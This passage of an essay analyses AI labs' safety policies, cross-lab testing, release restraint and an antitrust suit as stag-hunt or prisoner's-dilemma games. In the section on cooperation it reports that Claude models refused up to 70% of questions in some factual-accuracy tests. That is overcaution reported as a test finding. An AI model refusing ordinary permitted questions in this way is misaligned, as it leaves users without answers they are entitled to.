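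OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

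A lab in a deadlock or a one-off prisoner's dilemma would gain by cutting its safeguards straight away, so waiting for a rival to go first fits a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma better. OpenAI's conditions also resemble the lenient strategies that do well when players make mistakes, since OpenAI would not react to a rumour alone and would tell its rivals what it was doing. But the clause covers only the loosening of safeguards and does not commit OpenAI to adding them when a rival does.

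The law also limits how far OpenAI could relax its precautions. In a separate document, OpenAI explains how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those requirements stay the same even if a rival is lax, so trust matters only for precautions that go beyond them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies a similar idea to misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a weapon. Google reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. It does not use this argument for releasing models that could automate AI research, which makes sense because a rival's carelessness would not make it any safer for Google to lose control of its own model. However, Google may accept the level of security against theft that others use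 for similar models.

If every lab reasoned this way, the least careful one could set the standard for all. Suppose five labs have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model with safeguards rated 3. Each of the five could then justify dropping to 3 or just above it, even though none wanted lower standards.

Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one developer's protections do much less good if others don't adopt them. That resembles the minimum-effort game, where the lowest effort anyone chooses limits what everyone can earn. But Google DeepMind was describing the benefit to society, not its own payoff, and it did not promise to adopt the protections if the others did.

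Anthropic's policy comes closer to describing a game. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not be sure a model was safe. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

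Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, but it makes three promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead |
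| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To match or exceed their overall level of safety, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second promise implies that R is greater than T, because Anthropic would be careful if all its rivals were. Anthropic also refuses to be the only lab following the industry-wide list, which implies that P is greater than S. Together, these two rankings make the game a stag hunt.

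The promises also require more assurance for more demanding steps. The third promise need not delay anything, and one competitor's example is enough to trigger it. The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If that meant being 90% sure that four rivals all qualified, and Anthropic judged each independently, it would have to be about 97% sure of each one.

The first two promises probably would not bind Anthropic in a close race, because it would not have a clear lead and one careless rival would be enough to cancel the second promise. Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic will consider a model highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped double the rate of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further.

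That point may not be far off. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Anthropic's own test is stricter because it compares progress with the fastest sustained rate developers reached without much AI help.

A lab with prisoner's dilemma payoffs could have made the same promises if it thought the conditions would never hold. If it had a 2% chance of having to delay, and delaying would lower its payoff by 1, the promise would lower its expected payoff by only 0.02. Anthropic itself also judges whether the conditions hold, and it issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

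The February change also damaged trust. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Yet the new, weaker promise may be easier to believe. Under the old one, Anthropic might have had to accept S while its rivals raced. If Anthropic has stag hunt payoffs, it would want to keep the new one.

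In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A leading lab that believed this promise would have less to fear from slowing down, because OpenAI would no longer be trying to overtake it.

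The promise survived OpenAI's later restructuring, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. Euronews (2026) compared the charter with a document Altman published in April 2026, which stressed giving everyone access to AI and keeping power out of the hands of a few. The promise's purpose may be hard to reconcile with the company's newer principles, because helping one rival to finish first could concentrate power.

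The trigger may be close or may already have been met. In November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that some people expected AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by the following summer. OpenAI is still competing with every other leading lab, and it would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and likely enough to succeed. The promise has therefore not yet required it to give anything up.

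### Cooperation that has happened

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests each had run on the other's models. Each lab relaxed some of its safeguards so the other could see how the underlying models behaved. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Refusing kept them from making many false statements, but their accuracy was still low on the questions they did answer.

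Both labs risked embarrassment, and both published findings partly favourable to their rival. A lab that cared only about beating the other would have had little reason to do that. But they tested models that were already on the market, so the exercise revealed little about what either was developing. Each lab also got a free inspection from experts who had good reason to look for faults. If the inspection was worth more to a lab than the staff time and the risk of embarrassment, testing was a game of harmony and required little trust.

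Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. As in a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that passes on a warning helps its rivals and may get nothing back at the time. But the members deal with one another repeatedly, so they can stop sharing with a company that doesn't share in return. This is perhaps the best example of a repeated game among the labs, although outsiders can't tell what members withhold.

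The Frontier Model Forum also works on common methods. One of its technical reports describes ways to test safeguards, such as paying people to find flaws or having one team attack a system while another defends it. If labs used the same tests, they would be less likely to mistake an honest difference in methods for a broken promise.

The clearest case of one lab matching another is the use of outside evaluators. In September 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to them. Ten weeks later, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentioned OpenAI's "new somewhat embedded evaluators". OpenAI had therefore acted on the promise, although "somewhat" suggests it may not have gone as far as Anthropic proposed.

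Under Anthropic's separate rules for outside review of its risk reports, reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers, but at least one must see each section, with nothing removed except where the law requires it or to protect the company's legal rights. Anthropic then asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. Rivals can read those comments, so the review could raise their trust in Anthropic without giving them its secrets.

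*AI #197* (Zvi, 2026) reports that in December 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and five other companies jointly urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. None of them had to slow down or lose customers to sign, and each would be safer if the others followed the advice.

OpenAI expected cooperation of this kind to build trust. Its *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) recommended joint work on safety tests and more openness about how much each company invests in safety. The labs have since done some of the joint work. It is harder to show that this has made them trust one another more, or that they would trust one another if they had more to lose.

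### Holding back with no promise in return

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. It had no promise that its rivals would limit their own releases. According to the table of predictions, only a lab in a game of harmony would do this by default.

This was plausibly a Harmony game. If criminals had used the model in a major attack, Anthropic might have faced lawsuits, lost customers and attracted stricter regulation. So for that model, S could have been greater than P even for a lab that cared only about profit.

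Limited access also has simpler commercial explanations. A very large model uses a lot of scarce computing power, so a lab might prefer to sell it to a few important customers. Restricting access also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on the model's answers, and saying that a model is too dangerous for general release is good publicity.

Anthropic's next step gives some support to the safety explanation. In November it made Claude Fable 5.2 generally available but restricted Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with weaker safeguards. If computing power had been the only problem, Anthropic would have had no reason to treat the two differently. But a shortage of computing power may also have been a reason in April, and Anthropic had seven months to obtain more chips before the November release.

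Limiting a release is also different from slowing development, because a lab can keep using the model in its own research. Rivals then know less about how far ahead the lab is, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model this makes pacing harder to sustain.

Anthropic's delay to its next training run is better evidence of restraint in development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft before it began. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), which would take longer to reverse than a change of date.

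*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, in an offering that raised $81 billion. The news could still lower the share price, but not the amount Anthropic had already received.

The delay could fit the models in at least three ways. Waiting six weeks may have set Anthropic back so little that it was the best choice whatever rivals did, which would make this a game of harmony. The delay may also be a first step meant to build trust, as in Kydd's model of reassurance. Or Anthropic may have needed the time anyway, since better protection against theft has commercial value too.

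The delay is an imperfect signal because outsiders usually can't see when a training run begins, so a lab that meant to race could announce one just as easily. Evaluators inside Anthropic could confirm the start date, which would probably raise its rivals' trust more than another essay would.

OpenAI has held back in a different way, by delaying its public share sale. Altman attributed the delay to safety concerns in September, as Martin notes. Nervous investors could also have been a reason. The sale would have raised money for chips, so delaying it may slow OpenAI's development a little. Neither lab has matched the other's step, since Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale and OpenAI has not announced a training delay like Anthropic's.

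### Releases after the calls to slow down

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported a slower pace in mid-September 2026, but the releases that followed do not look like a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol within about ten days. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks according to the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

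Release dates are a poor measure of pacing, though. Labs train models months before releasing them, so most of the work on the autumn's models was probably done before September. A lab could have slowed its training that month and still had several finished models to sell. For the same reason, Anthropic's delay may not show up in its releases until well into 2027.

Evidence about research inside the labs is more relevant, and it suggests faster progress. Besides the report on Anthropic, Hashim and colleagues mention similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI in November. Some of this speed may come from AI the labs already had, in which case they could have become faster without choosing to.

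By a rough calculation, a short delay has little effect at this pace. If a lab progressed twice as fast as last year but stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make about 1.77 times last year's progress over the full year. Anthropic's delay affects one training run, not all its research, so the effect is probably smaller.

Anthropic is the only leading lab known to have delayed a training run since September, and even Anthropic seems to be moving faster than it was a year ago. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would do the same. Five days after the announcement, no other leading lab had said that it would. Five days is too short to conclude much, especially as a lab might slow down without saying so.

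### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claimed that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported.

The risk of losing such a case lowers R, and so raises the trust each lab needs to cooperate. The suit could also affect what labs are willing to say. "We will slow down if you do" is the most useful thing a lab can tell its rivals, because it shows how the lab ranks R against T. But it also sounds the most like an offer to make an agreement. A careful lawyer would probably prefer a vaguer statement, which would tell rivals less.

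Labs can still act separately, because US law treats an agreement between competitors much more harshly than decisions they make alone, even if one has watched the other first. Anthropic can announce a delay, and OpenAI can respond with its own. If these steps are visible, they are enough for cooperation in a stag hunt, but they are slower and easier to misread than a written agreement. Two labs that could not discuss what counted as a delay might each conclude that the other was cheating.

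US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, which may help to explain why the labs have asked for laws more readily than they have made agreements. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day in November, so the suit has not stopped them from speaking out. But the legal risk gives a lab that never wanted to slow down a respectable excuse not to. Altman, at least, would find it hard to use that excuse for precautions OpenAI can take alone, since he had already said, according to ABC News, that the company need not wait for an exemption.

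### What would separate the games

The same two labs may face one game when cooperation requires a small sacrifice and another when it requires a large one. Suppose that testing each other's models takes staff time worth 0.1 to a lab, but finding faults in its own models is worth 0.4. The lab gains 0.3 by taking part, so the game is harmony and its rival's motives hardly matter. A long delay might instead be a prisoner's dilemma, in which waiting lowers the lab's payoff by 2 if its rival races and by 1 if its rival also waits, compared with racing in each case.

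The labs' record of sharing tests and warnings is almost no evidence about whether they would keep to a long delay, because they would have shared them whether their payoffs for a delay were those of a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In 2019, OpenAI gave a good example of cooperation that requires little sacrifice. Companies that make USB connectors keep to the standard because a connector that didn't fit would be useless. This is no reason to think they would also agree to sell fewer connectors.

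If a lab took a step that set back its own work, knowing its rivals had already done the same, that would be better evidence than several more months of racing. If OpenAI or Google delayed a training run after confirming Anthropic's delay, with no law forcing it to, that would count against both a deadlock and a one-off prisoner's dilemma. If neither did, a stag hunt with too little trust would remain possible.

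Better inspection would make it easier to tell why a lab did not cooperate. Suppose evaluators reported that every leading lab had slowed down, and one lab then sped up. Distrust of the other labs would no longer be a convincing excuse, and prisoner's dilemma payoffs would be the likelier explanation. An observer would still have to rule out other changes, such as the lab lowering its estimate of the danger or starting to worry about a competitor outside the group.

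An accident could provide a similar test. If a fire or a chip shortage delayed one lab by three months, its closest rival could use the time to catch up on safety work or to extend its lead. A rival that raced only because it feared being overtaken would have less reason to hurry, while one that wanted to win whatever other labs did would try to get further ahead.

Whether a lab supports regulation can help identify a deadlock. A lab that prefers an open race to joint restraint should oppose a law that binds every lab equally. It might praise such a law in public while lobbying privately to weaken it, so its lobbying would be better evidence than its public statements. But a lab might also oppose a particular bill only because it is badly written.

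A stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma are the hardest games to tell apart, because labs in both copy their rivals. Labs would behave differently in the two games if they could cheat without being caught or thought the race was nearly over. In either case, a lab that was sure its rivals were holding back would speed up only if it had prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Outsiders would probably need an inspector or an employee to tell them whether the lab had sped up, and they might find out too late to respond.
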